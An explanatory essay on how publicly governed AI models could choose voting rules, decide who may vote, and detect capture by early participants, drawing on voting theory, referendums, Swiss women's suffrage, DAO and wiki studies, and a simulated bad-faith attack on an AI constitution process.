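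Berker and colleagues argue that this procedure would make it harder for an incumbent to change the method for personal advantage. It also suits AI training, where a small set of evaluators stands in for a much larger public and a different set might have given a different result. But if some voters move a draft up their ballots, the chosen method can change and the draft can end up lower. A consistent method can also be unfair, for example by reliably ignoring a minority. A method that always returned the same ranking, whatever the votes, would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues exclude methods that don't treat all options and voters alike.

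### Voting on criteria

People with no opinion about counting methods may still have views about which criteria a decision or method should meet. Organisers usually set these criteria themselves, as when Anthropic and its partner chose the cut-off for including statements in the public constitution.

*Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri, 2025) develops a proposal by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi to have voters rank criteria and use their rankings to choose the voting method. In the paper's example, three voters rank six criteria. Each criterion gets Borda points from these rankings, and the score for each of seven methods is the total points of the criteria it meets. Copeland's method, which picks the option with the most head-to-head wins, and Kemeny's, which finds the ranking closest to everyone's ballots, tie for first with 54 points. Plurality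 scores 42 and Borda scores 41.

Three of the six criteria resemble one another, since all of them concern majorities. Suppose the organisers decide to keep only one of these three, and the voters rank the remaining four criteria in the same order as before. The winning method depends on which one the organisers keep:

| Majority criterion kept | Winning method | Points | Points for the next best |
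|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an option that beats every other head-to-head | Copeland, Kemeny and a third pairwise method, maximin | 23 | 22 |
| Never choose an option that loses to every other | Borda | 30 | 23 |
| Choose an option that more than half the voters rank first | Plurality | 30 | 23 |

Whoever edits the list of criteria can therefore choose among the main methods without changing anyone's answers. Participants who vote on the criteria should also be able to add new ones and to object when two overlap.

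### When members disagree about the right procedure

Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes a way to decide without agreeing on a procedure. Each member names the procedure they think is right. The group works out what each of these would choose and adopts the option that the most members' procedures support. If $x$ is the list of everyone's rankings and $f_i$ is the procedure that member $i$ thinks is right, the group picks the option $y$ that maximises

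$$\#\{i: f_i(x)=y\}$$

In the earlier example of nine members and four drafts, suppose three members believe in plurality, two in Borda, two in pairwise majority and two in Black's rule, which uses pairwise majority if some draft beats all the others and Borda if none does. Plurality selects A, Borda selects B, and the other two procedures both select C. C wins because four members believe in procedures that select it, even though plurality has more believers than any other single procedure.

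This respects members' views about procedure without making anyone give theirs up. But it isn't neutral between those views, because it counts the procedures' results by plurality, and a member who objects to plurality could object to this use of it too.

It also gives people a reason to lie. If the members know one another's rankings and may name only plurality, Borda or pairwise majority, each can name the method that gives the result they like best. Four then name Borda, three plurality and two pairwise majority, so B wins, just as it would in a plurality vote on methods. If they may name any procedure, each can invent one that picks their favourite draft. Dietrich's proposal then becomes an ordinary plurality vote on the drafts, which A wins by three votes to two, two and two.

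### Which standards people can game

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, let people report a wider range of standards and look for decisions that satisfy as many people as possible. They sort standards by whether they concern the votes, the rule, the outcome or some combination:

| Type | Concerns | Example on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Votes | At least seven members must vote |
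| Procedural | Rule | Use the Borda count |
| Consequentialist | Outcome | Don't let the model give medical advice |
| Blackbox | Votes and outcome | Don't adopt a draft if everyone prefers another |
| Caudal | Rule and outcome | Use plurality, but any rule will do if my draft wins |
| Exigent | Other combinations | Require unanimity if the chair votes, and a majority otherwise |

If everyone's standards are procedural, or everyone's are blackbox, a single rule can satisfy as many people as possible whatever the votes are. If the standards are a mix of both types, there may be no such rule. The group could pick a different rule for each set of votes, but then it would have trouble explaining its decisions honestly.

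Abramowitz and Mattei use Black's rule to show why. Suppose no draft beats all the others, so the rule falls back on Borda, and the organisers tell a member who insists on Borda that they used it. Borda alone would have picked the same winner, but if one draft had beaten all the others, the organisers would have used pairwise majority instead. They have therefore misled the member if the member's standard is procedural, but not if it is a blackbox standard, which can be checked from the votes and the outcome.

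Their paper is about organisers who mislead members, but its categories also help show when members can mislead organisers. A procedural standard is hard to exploit before anyone knows how people will vote, so a panel could collect these standards before it sees any drafts. Collecting them early doesn't help with consequentialist standards, which are in effect votes on substance. It also doesn't stop a member from writing an escape clause into a caudal standard, or into many exigent ones, and using it later.

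Even a structural standard such as a quorum can be abused, because if seven of the nine members must vote, any three can block a decision by not voting. The blackbox standard in the table favours nobody in particular, but a member could write one that fixes an outcome they like for each likely set of votes. A sponsor could limit the damage by accepting only general standards and setting an early deadline, though this would exclude some of the things people care about most.

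### What people choose when asked

Experts don't agree on a best method either. At a 2010 workshop in Normandy, 22 specialists in voting theory used approval voting to judge 18 ways to elect a mayor. Fifteen approved of approval voting itself, ten of instant-runoff, and none of plurality.

Laboratory experiments can separate people's interests from their views about rules, although the best-known ones concern thresholds rather than counting methods. In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms* (2013), Dirk Engelmann and Hans Peter Grüner had participants choose the threshold for passing a proposal after each privately knew what they stood to gain or lose from it. Many considered the whole group's earnings when choosing the threshold but voted selfishly on the proposal itself. When gains and losses were lopsided, groups that chose their own threshold did better than groups that had to use simple majority.

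In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (2020), Engelmann, Grüner and two colleagues asked people to choose a voting threshold before they knew their own stakes. On average, participants adjusted the threshold in the right direction, but some protected minorities too little and others too much. So people don't choose rules purely out of self-interest, even when they know their interests, and not knowing them doesn't guarantee a good choice. The stakes in these experiments were small sums of money, though, and a party that could lose half its seats may be less generous.

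New Zealand has held three referendums on how to elect its parliament. In the first, in 1992, 84.7% of voters wanted to replace first-past-the-post, which is plurality voting in each district. A second question offered four replacements, and 70.5% chose a mixed-member proportional system (MMP), which gives parties seats roughly in line with their share of the vote. The government then held a binding vote between first-past-the-post and MMP in 1993, and MMP won with 53.9%. The organisers used plurality to choose among the four replacements, but any reasonable method would have picked an option with 70.5% of first choices.

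In 2011, 57.8% voted to keep MMP. On the separate question of which alternative they preferred, first-past-the-post led the four options with 46.7% of the valid votes, while about a third of voters left the question blank or spoiled it. No alternative had a majority, so the counting method could have mattered this time if most people had wanted a change.

The counting method changed the result in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island in 2016, when voters ranked five electoral systems. First-past-the-post would have won under a plurality count, with 31% of first choices against 29% for mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). The province used instant-runoff instead, and MMP won the last round by 52% to 43%, with the remaining ballots exhausted. Turnout was only 36%, and the government did not adopt MMP. Voters narrowly rejected it in a second referendum in 2019.

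In British Columbia, the government let a randomly selected assembly of 160 citizens choose a new electoral system, but set the threshold for approving it. The assembly voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats. In May 2005, 57.7% of the province's voters supported the change, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had required 60% of the total vote. In 2001, the governing party had won 77 of the 79 seats with 57.6% of the vote under the existing system. The government put the question to voters again in 2009 with the same threshold, and support fell to 39%.

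## Letting participants decide who may vote

All the referendums on electoral systems started from an existing electoral roll. A group that votes on its own membership can't start from one, because the vote itself decides who is on the roll.

Suppose all nine panel members come from one country and somebody proposes adding four people from another. Four members are in favour, five are against, and the four candidates would all vote yes. The proposal fails by five to four if only the present members vote and passes by eight to five if the candidates vote too, so whoever chooses who may vote determines the result.

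Countries also face the problem of deciding who may vote. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) asks who should approve a treaty to end the conflict in Northern Ireland. In 1998, 71% voted yes in a referendum in Northern Ireland, and 94% did in a separate one in the Republic of Ireland. People in Great Britain had no vote, although the treaty concerned part of their state.

One safeguard for thresholds, requiring a rule change to pass under both the old rule and the new one, does little for changes in membership. The four candidates would still need the present members' approval, so five members could keep them out. If five members instead proposed to expel the other four, they would win by five to four in the old group and by five to nothing in the new one.

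### Who ought to belong

According to Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Schumpeter* (2020), the economist let each community define its own "people", even if it excluded some because of their religion, sex or economic status. This has the practical advantage that somebody can always hold the vote. But Elliott (1994), in *Joseph A. Schumpeter and the Theory of Democracy*, points out that such an electorate could in theory be very narrow. Under Schumpeter's approach, if three panel members had voted off the other six, those three would be the people, and the six would have no democratic ground for complaint. For an AI model used in many countries, the first panel could decide whether anyone from other countries ever joined it.

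A second answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed this in 1970 and had doubts about it almost at once. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) retell his story of a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted that kind of conclusion in 2007. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. To escape this circle, Goodin would include everyone any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote, through representatives.

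In Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), a collection of papers on who should take part in which decisions, the philosopher David Miller objects that having a stake doesn't always entitle someone to a vote. Job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They are entitled to fair consideration. A vote may not help them if the other voters outnumber them.

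If the principle were applied to an AI model, it would give a vote to people who never use the model, such as someone whose job application the model screens. A company could only approximate such an electorate, perhaps with a random sample from every country. It would also have to decide whether people with more at stake deserve more votes, as Dahl thought the principle might imply. For example, someone who lives far from a doctor has more at stake in the rule about medical advice than someone who lives next to a hospital. Fung and Gray also list weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak, or a duty on decision makers to review the effects on outsiders. A company could provide these much more easily, but it would still make the decision itself.

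Dahl later proposed, in 1989, including all adults who are subject to the group's binding decisions. Miller finds this more convincing, because laws backed by force shape a person's life and a vote gives some protection against domination. But "subject" is hard to define. In a paper in Bowman's collection, Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius try out the definition that a person is subject to a law if a court could apply it to them. The USA PATRIOT Act forbids anyone anywhere to give "material support" to terrorists, so on this definition the whole world should have voted on it. A definition that covers only the people whom a law requires to do something excludes too many people, since those who never drive would lose their vote on seat belts.

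Miller replies that a law most people will never encounter doesn't shape their lives, and that states should mostly stop making laws that reach so far. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) think the best way to resolve the difficulties is to treat subjection as one way of being affected.

An AI model illustrates why they may be right. Its written principles bind the model, not the public. When it refuses to give a user medical advice, it isn't ordering the user to do anything. Read strictly, Dahl's later principle would give users a vote on the company's terms of use, which do bind them, but would give nobody a vote on how the model behaves. The principle has more force where a government uses the model to decide benefit claims. Elsewhere, it would cover the model's behavior only if "subject" were read to mean "affected".

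Miller advises against looking only at who votes. A group can also change where its decisions apply and which questions it decides. A company could let a panel in each country decide how the model discusses that country's elections, and keep a common panel for rules that must be the same everywhere. People would then have less reason to fight over who sits on the common panel. Somebody would still have to sort the questions into national and common ones, and some, like medical advice, could fit in either category.

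### How one admission leads to the next

Whichever principle a group starts from, its membership may later change. Roberts (2015), in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, models a club whose members vote by majority on how large it should be. People join in a fixed order, and those who join later always have a stronger preference for a large club. The middle member in this order decides, because half the others will side with her whichever way she votes. Each admission makes the middle member someone who wants a larger club than the previous one did.

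In one of Roberts's cases, members share the cost of something they all use, so the middle member always wants more people to share it. Suppose the panel is like this, with nine members and room for 21, and that it admits people in pairs. Its middle member always wants four more people than it has, and her dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the panel's size and the size she wants.

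| Members now | Middle member | Size she wants | Final size if voters look one step ahead | Final size if they look further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5th | 13 | 21 | 11 |
| 11 | 6th | 15 | 21 | 11 |
| 13 | 7th | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| 17 | 9th | 21 | 21 | 21 |

If members look only one step ahead, the panel grows from 9 to 13, then to 17 and 21. The fifth member wanted a panel of 13 but ends up with one of 21.

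If members care enough about later meetings, the panel admits two people and stops. Once the panel has 11 members, the sixth member would like 15, but she can see that any growth will continue to 21. Since 21 is six more than she wants and 11 is only four fewer, she votes against growth. The fifth member can predict this and settles for 11.

Roberts proves that once a club of this kind starts to grow or shrink, it keeps moving in the same direction until it reaches a size where it stays. As in the example, it can stay at a size that its middle member dislikes. Such sizes are fragile, so if an unexpected event upsets the balance at 11, the panel will grow and won't return to 11.

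Other clubs divide up a fixed benefit, so each member wants the smallest club that still includes her. Suppose a club of five would be stable, members badly want to keep their places, and everyone knows the order in which people would have to leave. A club of nine then shrinks to five, because the last five in line to leave are a majority. A club of ten stays at ten, because those five need a sixth vote and whoever cast it would lose her place. This result depends on the order being known. On a real panel any five members might combine, and nobody could be sure of being the one left out.

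### Reforms that rulers want and still refuse

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, who build on Roberts's work in the version of their paper that came out in 2012, show that this kind of foresight can block a reform everyone would like. In their example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Under a constitutional monarchy the middle class would feel secure enough to invest, which would make the elite richer too. But the middle class would also gain the power to choose the next regime, and it likes democracy best. With invented numbers for what each group gets per year:

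| Regime | Elite | Middle class | Who chooses the next regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | 5 | 1 | Elite |
| Constitutional monarchy | 8 | 5 | Middle class |
| Democracy | 2 | 8 | Middle class |

The way to solve this is to start at the end:

1. In a democracy, the middle class has what it likes best and changes nothing.
2. In a constitutional monarchy, the middle class can go from 5 to 8 by moving to democracy, so it does.
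3. In an absolute monarchy, the elite can keep 5 a year, or take 8 for one year and 2 a year after that. Reform gains it 3 in the first year and costs it 3 in every later year, so an elite that expects to be around for more than two years refuses.

Both groups would do better under constitutional monarchy than under absolute monarchy, but they remain under absolute monarchy because constitutional monarchy would not last.

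A stricter rule for further changes would help here. If moving on to democracy required the elite's consent, constitutional monarchy would last, so the elite would agree to it. The middle class would get 5 instead of 1 but give up hope of 8. Entrenchment usually slows reform, but it can sometimes make a first reform possible if the elite believes the rule will hold.

People who gain the vote don't always want to extend it further, either. In Bowman's collection, Goodin recalls that before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper expected the middle classes to help workers get the vote once they had it themselves. But after the Act enfranchised them, they were in no hurry to do so, and the next major extension came in 1867.

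### Why a small electorate can last

In one of Roberts's two cases the middle member always wants a larger club, and in the other she always wants a smaller one. In an appendix, Gafni gives voters a reason for each at the same time. They share out a benefit among themselves, so they want to be few. They also want correct decisions, and a majority of many fairly reliable people is right more often than a majority of a few. The possible electorates are nested, so that the group of three contains the group of two, and so on. If $i$ people vote, each of them gets

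$$\lambda\cdot\frac1i+(1-\lambda)\Pr(\text{a majority of the } i \text{ voters is right})$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the shared benefit. Everybody else gets only the second part. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.6 and each voter, judging independently, is right 60% of the time:

| Number of voters | Value to each voter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.459 |
| 5 | 0.393 |
| 9 | 0.360 |
| 15 | 0.355 |
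| 217 | 0.402 |

Electorates of one, three and 217 voters are all stable. An electorate of three would refuse to expand to 217 because each member would lose by it, while an electorate of fifteen would agree unanimously because each member would gain.

But the fifteen could also shrink their group. Nine of them gain slightly by dropping the other six. Five of the nine then gain by dropping the other four, and three of the five by dropping the other two. The group can therefore grow to 217 or shrink to three, depending on which proposal it considers first.

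The large electorate stops being stable when there is more to share out. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, only the very small electorates are stable. The large electorate also stops being stable when individuals become better judges, because extra voters then add little. Three people who are each right 90% of the time have a correct majority about 97% of the time. Gafni notes that if AI improves people's judgement, the stable group of voters may become much smaller. If voters all consulted the same model, they would also tend to make the same mistakes, and adding voters would help even less.

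A sponsor can partly control this by starting with a large panel and leaving members little to divide among themselves. For instance, it can pay a fixed fee per person, so that expelling a colleague doesn't raise anyone's pay.

### Swiss men vote on votes for women

In 1959 Switzerland's all-male electorate voted on whether women should be allowed to vote in federal elections, and 66.9% said no. In February 1971 the men voted again, and 65.7% said yes. Both figures come from the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021). *Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (Tobler, 2018) reports that about 58% of the men took part in the second vote.

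Switzerland had faced some pressure from abroad to let women vote, though nobody could force male voters to approve it. In 1968 the government planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage. Women's groups protested, and the Council of Europe refused the exception, according to Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons*.

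The 1971 amendment left each canton to decide who could vote in cantonal and local elections. Only 28.7% of men in the half-canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden had supported the amendment, and 39.9% in neighbouring Appenzell Ausserrhoden, according to Le News' *Swiss fact some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017). Ausserrhoden narrowly gave women the cantonal vote in 1989. The men of Innerrhoden refused to do so in 1973, 1982 and 1990, according to National Geographic's *Non! Nein! No! A Country That Wouldn’t Let Women Vote Till 1971* (2016).

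Theresa Rohner and other residents then went to the Federal Supreme Court. The canton relied on the exception from 1971. In November 1990 the court ruled that the equality clause Switzerland had added to its constitution in 1981 took priority, and that the canton had had nine years to comply. Tobler explains that simply striking down the canton's refusal would have led to another vote by the same men. The court instead read the word "citizens" in the cantonal constitution as including women, with immediate effect, and women took part in the cantonal assembly the following April.

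Outside correction worked because the court could change the electorate without its consent, but it came very late. The same court had turned women away in 1923 and 1928. When 1,414 women filed a complaint in 1956, the court rejected it on the ground that any change was up to the legislature and the democratic process, in which only men could vote. By 1990 there was an equality clause, and women had been able to vote on it because the federal electorate had opened to them ten years before that vote. An AI panel that wants a similar safeguard would need an arbiter who hears complaints from non-members, applies a written standard and can order an admission without sending it back to the panel.

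The ruling also bears out the elite's fears in the monarchy example. The 1971 exception assured reluctant cantons that the reform would go no further without their consent, and that assurance lasted 19 years. Its end was good for the women of Innerrhoden, but it might make other groups less likely to trust a similar promise when deciding whether to admit newcomers.

### Why voters share the vote

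Elsewhere in Switzerland, men gave women the vote without a court order. Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel had voted for the federal proposal on women's suffrage in 1959, and after it failed they began admitting women to cantonal and municipal elections. Their choice is hard to explain if voters care only about their own influence, since it cut each man's share of the vote by about half.

Gafni notes that the literature usually attributes such extensions of the vote either to the threat of revolt by people without it or to conflict among those who have it. In the first explanation, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed in 2000, an elite that fears revolt gives up power to make its promises believable, as Lagunoff's elite does. This explanation fits Britain's 1832 reform, which followed riots.

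Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of the elite can gain from a wider franchise even when nobody threatens it. When the electorate is small, politicians win by giving favours to a few decisive voters. When it is large, favours become expensive, and politicians do better by promising clean water or sewers for everyone. Existing voters who receive no favours may therefore want a larger electorate. Lizzeri and Persico point to the growth of public health spending in nineteenth-century British towns, though crowded towns had reason to build sewers regardless of who could vote.

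Neither explanation fits the Swiss case well. Swiss women protested, but they were not about to overthrow the state, and it isn't obvious which men stood to gain from different public spending. Support among men rose from 33.1% to 65.7% in twelve years. Some men may have seen that little had gone wrong in Vaud or Geneva, and others may have come to think that excluding women was unfair, but these models don't include either reason for voters to change their minds.

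## Detecting and limiting capture by early participants

The men of Innerrhoden could keep women from voting for so long because the men had the vote first and only they could vote on whether to extend it. Any group that votes on its own rules gives its first members a similar advantage, because they choose the rules that later members join under.

This isn't always capture. Founders often do most of the work, and the participants at 412 Food Rescue willingly gave three staff members nearly half the vote. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the difference, but each of the four main ways of keeping control leaves something to measure:

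| How early members keep control | What an organiser can measure |
|---|---|
| They start with a large share of the votes | The smallest number of people who could change the rules together |
| Other members stop voting | Turnout among later members, and the early members' share of the votes cast |
| They control the agenda | The share of proposals that come from early members, and how often other people's proposals reach a vote |
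| They decide who joins and whose work passes review | How many newcomers gain voting or reviewing rights each year, and how often reviewers reject experienced outsiders |

A group can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) similarly says that in online organisations whose members vote with tokens, ownership, turnout, the power to make proposals and the power to carry them out can each be concentrated among different people.

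### A large initial share of the votes

Suppose 100 people govern an AI model by voting with tokens. The twenty who joined first hold 4 tokens each, and the eighty who came later hold a quarter of a token each. If every token is one vote, the twenty have 80 of the 100 votes. If a member's number of votes is instead the square root of their number of tokens, each early member has 2 votes and each later member has half a vote, so each group has 40 votes.

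| | One vote per token | Square root of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early members' share of the votes | 80% | 50% |
| Fewest people with more than half the votes | 13 | 21 |
| Fewest people with at least two-thirds | 17 | 47 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The second row is the *Nakamoto coefficient*, a common measure of concentration in blockchain organisations. The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person has everything. For a group that votes on its own rules, the third row matters most if rule changes need two-thirds of the vote. Under one vote per token, the twenty can rewrite any rule without anyone else's votes. Under square-root voting, they can only block changes, which takes 14 of them. The later members can also block changes, but they need 54 people.

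*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that both coefficients improve in general when a group moves from counting tokens to counting square roots. The proof takes the list of accounts as given, though, and people can open more accounts. Somebody who divides $x$ tokens equally among $m$ accounts has

$$m\sqrt{x/m}=\sqrt{mx}$$

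votes. An early member with 4 tokens in sixteen accounts therefore has 8 votes instead of 2. If all twenty do this, they have 160 votes out of 200, which is 80% again. Even four accounts each would give them 80 votes out of 120, enough to change the rules. Square roots are useful only if the group can check that each person has one account, and many token-voting organisations let people take part anonymously.

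False accounts also distort the measurements, since twenty people with sixteen accounts each look like 320 small holders. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) argues that token ownership per account is a poor guide to decentralisation for reasons like this, and proposes a measure based on blocs of voters. An organiser could look for accounts that nearly always vote the same way. Such accounts act as one voter, whether they belong to one person or to several people who agree.

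### How concentrated token votes are

Most of the evidence on unequal votes comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which members vote with tokens, and software on a blockchain carries out many of the decisions. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research. In one study of 342 DAOs, voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power.

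Delegation can concentrate votes further. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) reports that in January 2023, twelve token holders in an organisation called Gas DAO had more than half the tokens, but only three delegates had more than half the voting power. Pahari's *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) finds that delegation, token registration and *staking* (locking tokens up) all contribute to concentration, although designers introduced them to improve security or participation.

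Large holders are not always early participants, however, since anyone can buy tokens. But founders, investors and contributors usually receive some at the start, and free distributions to existing users also favour early participants. Balietti and colleagues cite a study of 872 DAOs that looked directly at project owners, developers and other insiders. In 7.54% of them, or about 66, insiders had enough votes on average to decide alone. That is a serious problem for those DAOs, but in the rest insiders needed other voters' support.

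Votes do not always become more concentrated over time. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) covers Uniswap, a token exchange, from the start of its voting system in September 2020 until April 2022. The largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average, but concentration fell gradually over the period.

Counting each vote twice, once by weight and once by head, shows large holders' influence more directly. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, did something close to this for Polkadot, a blockchain whose token holders vote on spending and software. Polkadot gives extra weight to people who lock up their tokens for longer. In about 17% of referendums, the weighted result differed from how most voting accounts voted. This isn't quite a count by head, because one person can have several accounts. Any organiser with a list of ballots can make the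 same comparison in minutes.

### An experiment with "early adopters"

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) tested unequal tokens in a vote about an AI model. They recruited 114 Americans who used generative AI and showed them a language model's interpretation of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed it with a chatbot and one another on a platform called Inclusive.AI, then had 48 hours to divide their tokens among four options for improving the model.

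The platform randomly assigned each person to one of four voting systems. In two of them, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, 20% of participants received 80% of the tokens, as in the example of the hundred people, to imitate early adopters. One system in each pair used weighted voting, where votes are proportional to tokens, and the other used quadratic voting, where 4 tokens give 2 votes.

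| Voting system | People | Keep the current model | Give more specific facts | Add a user feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic, 80% of tokens to 20% of people | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Weighted, 80% of tokens to 20% of people | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

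The percentages are the average share of tokens that people put on each option. They add up to less than 100%, possibly because some people left tokens unspent. The options ranked in the same order under all four systems, with "more facts" first.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that early adopters influenced the outcome, because the gap between the last two options was smaller when tokens were unequal. The table can't show this, because it averages how each person split their own tokens and so counts everyone equally, however many tokens they hold. Suppose six people out of thirty hold 80% of the tokens and put them all on the feedback loop, while the other 24 put everything on more facts. The table would report 20% for the feedback loop, even though it would have won a weighted vote with 80%.

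The gap shrank only from 10.7 to 8.9 points under quadratic voting and from 10.3 to 5.4 under weighted voting. Each system had only about thirty people, and their answers varied widely, so chance could easily explain these decreases.

The significant results about voting systems relate to how participants felt. Quadratic voting and equal tokens were each associated with less concern about unexpected outcomes, with regression coefficients of 0.48 (p = 0.013) and 0.40 (p = 0.038), and the combination of the two had a coefficient of 1.15 (p = 0.002). Equal tokens were also associated with a stronger sense of political equality (0.81, p < 0.001). Oddly, average satisfaction was highest under quadratic voting with unequal tokens, at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.89 to 3.96 for the other three systems.

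A sponsor can learn something from this about which systems people will trust, but little about capture. The platform chose its "early adopters" at random, so they had no interests in common, and nobody could vote to change the distribution of tokens. A better test would give the extra tokens to people who already favour one option, publish the weighted totals, and then let everyone vote on whether to keep the distribution.

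### When later members stop voting

Under square-root voting, the twenty early members have half of all votes. But most groups count only the votes people cast. If forty of the eighty later members don't vote, the twenty have 40 of the 60 votes cast. That is two-thirds, so they can change the rules alone without getting any more tokens.

Turnout in DAOs is usually far lower than that. Balietti and colleagues report one estimate that it averages 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations, and another that it had fallen to between 1% and 2%. These figures exaggerate the loss of interest, since many people hold tokens as an investment and may never have intended to vote, but when turnout is this low, a few people can still win a vote.

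Low turnout also helps newcomers with money. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy gathered enough tokens to pass a proposal at Compound, a lending service, to move part of its funds into a vault Humpy controlled. The two sides settled before any funds moved. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, reports that in 2021 somebody tried to take over Venus, another lending service, by promising $29 million in tokens to anyone who supported the proposal. An organiser who watches only the founders could miss this kind of capture.

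Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could raise turnout by voting on people's behalf, according to preferences they have stated in advance. That might work, but if thousands of people used the same agent, its provider would have some influence over all their votes.

### Who writes the ballot

Members who control the agenda can win without controlling many votes, by leaving options off the ballot or wording one to attract support. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that people's votes are associated with the proposal author's own choice, the stance an option takes and its position on the list.

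The association with the author's choice is the hardest to interpret, because voters may follow the author, or authors may propose what they already know to be popular. The effect of position is easier to test, because a group can show each voter the options in a random order and see whether the first one still does better. The group also needs a record of proposals that didn't reach the ballot, so it can check whether someone is controlling what does. Without that record, it can't tell whether outsiders have stopped making proposals because they are content or because they have given up.

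### Who gets in and whose work survives

The best evidence on early leaders comes from wikis, where a few administrators can block users and restrict who may edit a page. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that large membership organisations come to be controlled by a small group, a tendency he called the iron law of oligarchy. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 of the largest wikis at Wikia (now Fandom), using every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

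They found three patterns as wikis grew:

- Wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators. For each increase of one log unit in the number of contributors (a little under threefold, if the logarithm is natural), the odds of adding one were 0.81 times as high.
- Administrators did more of the administrative work. A 1% rise in the number of accounts went with a 3% rise in their administrative edits, after controlling for the total amount of such work.
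- Administrators undid more edits by experienced contributors. A 1% rise in accounts went with a 5% rise, after controlling for how much those contributors wrote.

The third pattern is the most worrying. A beginner's edit may break a rule the beginner hasn't read. Experienced contributors know the standards, so frequent reversals of their edits suggest that administrators and other regulars want different things. The data can't show who was right, or whether anyone else wanted to be an administrator. The findings are also averages from old data, and Shaw and Hill note that some wikis were more democratic than others.

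*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) helps explain why some groups resist capture. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia, introduced far-right bias and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian Wikipedia, which is similar in age and size and faced similar threats, largely avoided this. Interviews with people from both communities pointed to three differences: the Croatian site was an attractive target, had been slow to open its administrative positions to others, and relied on personal relationships more than on formal procedures. Two cases can't prove which of these mattered, but a group can check early whether its administrative positions are open to others by counting how many people have gained administrative rights since the first year.

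### The takeover of Steem

A 2020 fight over Steem, the blockchain behind the social network Steemit, involved several of these problems. Steem's token holders elect 20 witnesses, who run the network and decide which version of its software to use. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had found that these seats seldom went to new witnesses and that a few large shareholders might control them.

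The company that founded Steemit had collected a large share of the tokens at the beginning and promised not to vote with them. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company, which gave him about 30% of all tokens, but he had not made that promise himself. The witnesses quickly adopted software that froze the tokens so that he could not vote with them or move them.

In March several cryptocurrency exchanges backed Sun by voting with tokens that their customers had deposited. Together they had enough votes to replace the witnesses, and the new witnesses lifted the freeze. The exchanges had to lock their customers' tokens to vote, and Steem releases locked tokens only in thirteen weekly installments, as *SteemOps* (2021) explains. Many users then moved to a copy of the network called Hive, which left out Sun's tokens.

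Sun used a founder's share to take control, which is the danger this kind of group most needs to plan for. But the witnesses had protected their own seats by cancelling a rival's votes without first asking the token holders. A limit written into the software in 2016 would have been better than a promise or an emergency freeze, because it would have bound whoever held the tokens, and nobody would have had to decide during a dispute whose votes were legitimate.

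### A simulated attack on an AI constitution

Beltoft and colleagues simulate capture in their process for revising the constitution of a national AI model. In each of 100 rounds, 1,000 citizens propose 20 provisions and can claim that an existing provision is in dispute. A committee of 50 decides. Half its members are developers, and the rest are citizens drawn by lot who serve for the whole run.

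Each provision is either harmful or harmless. Honest committee members recognise which it is 85% of the time, and members acting in bad faith vote the wrong way 95% of the time. A provision passes if at least half the committee supports it. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the provisions in the final text are harmless. The process "tolerates" a given share of bad-faith citizens if at least 95% of runs succeed.

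That share depends on what the bad citizens do. If they propose harmful provisions, the process tolerates 55%. If they flood the committee with false claims of disagreement, it tolerates 80%. If half of them do one and half do the other, it tolerates 65%.

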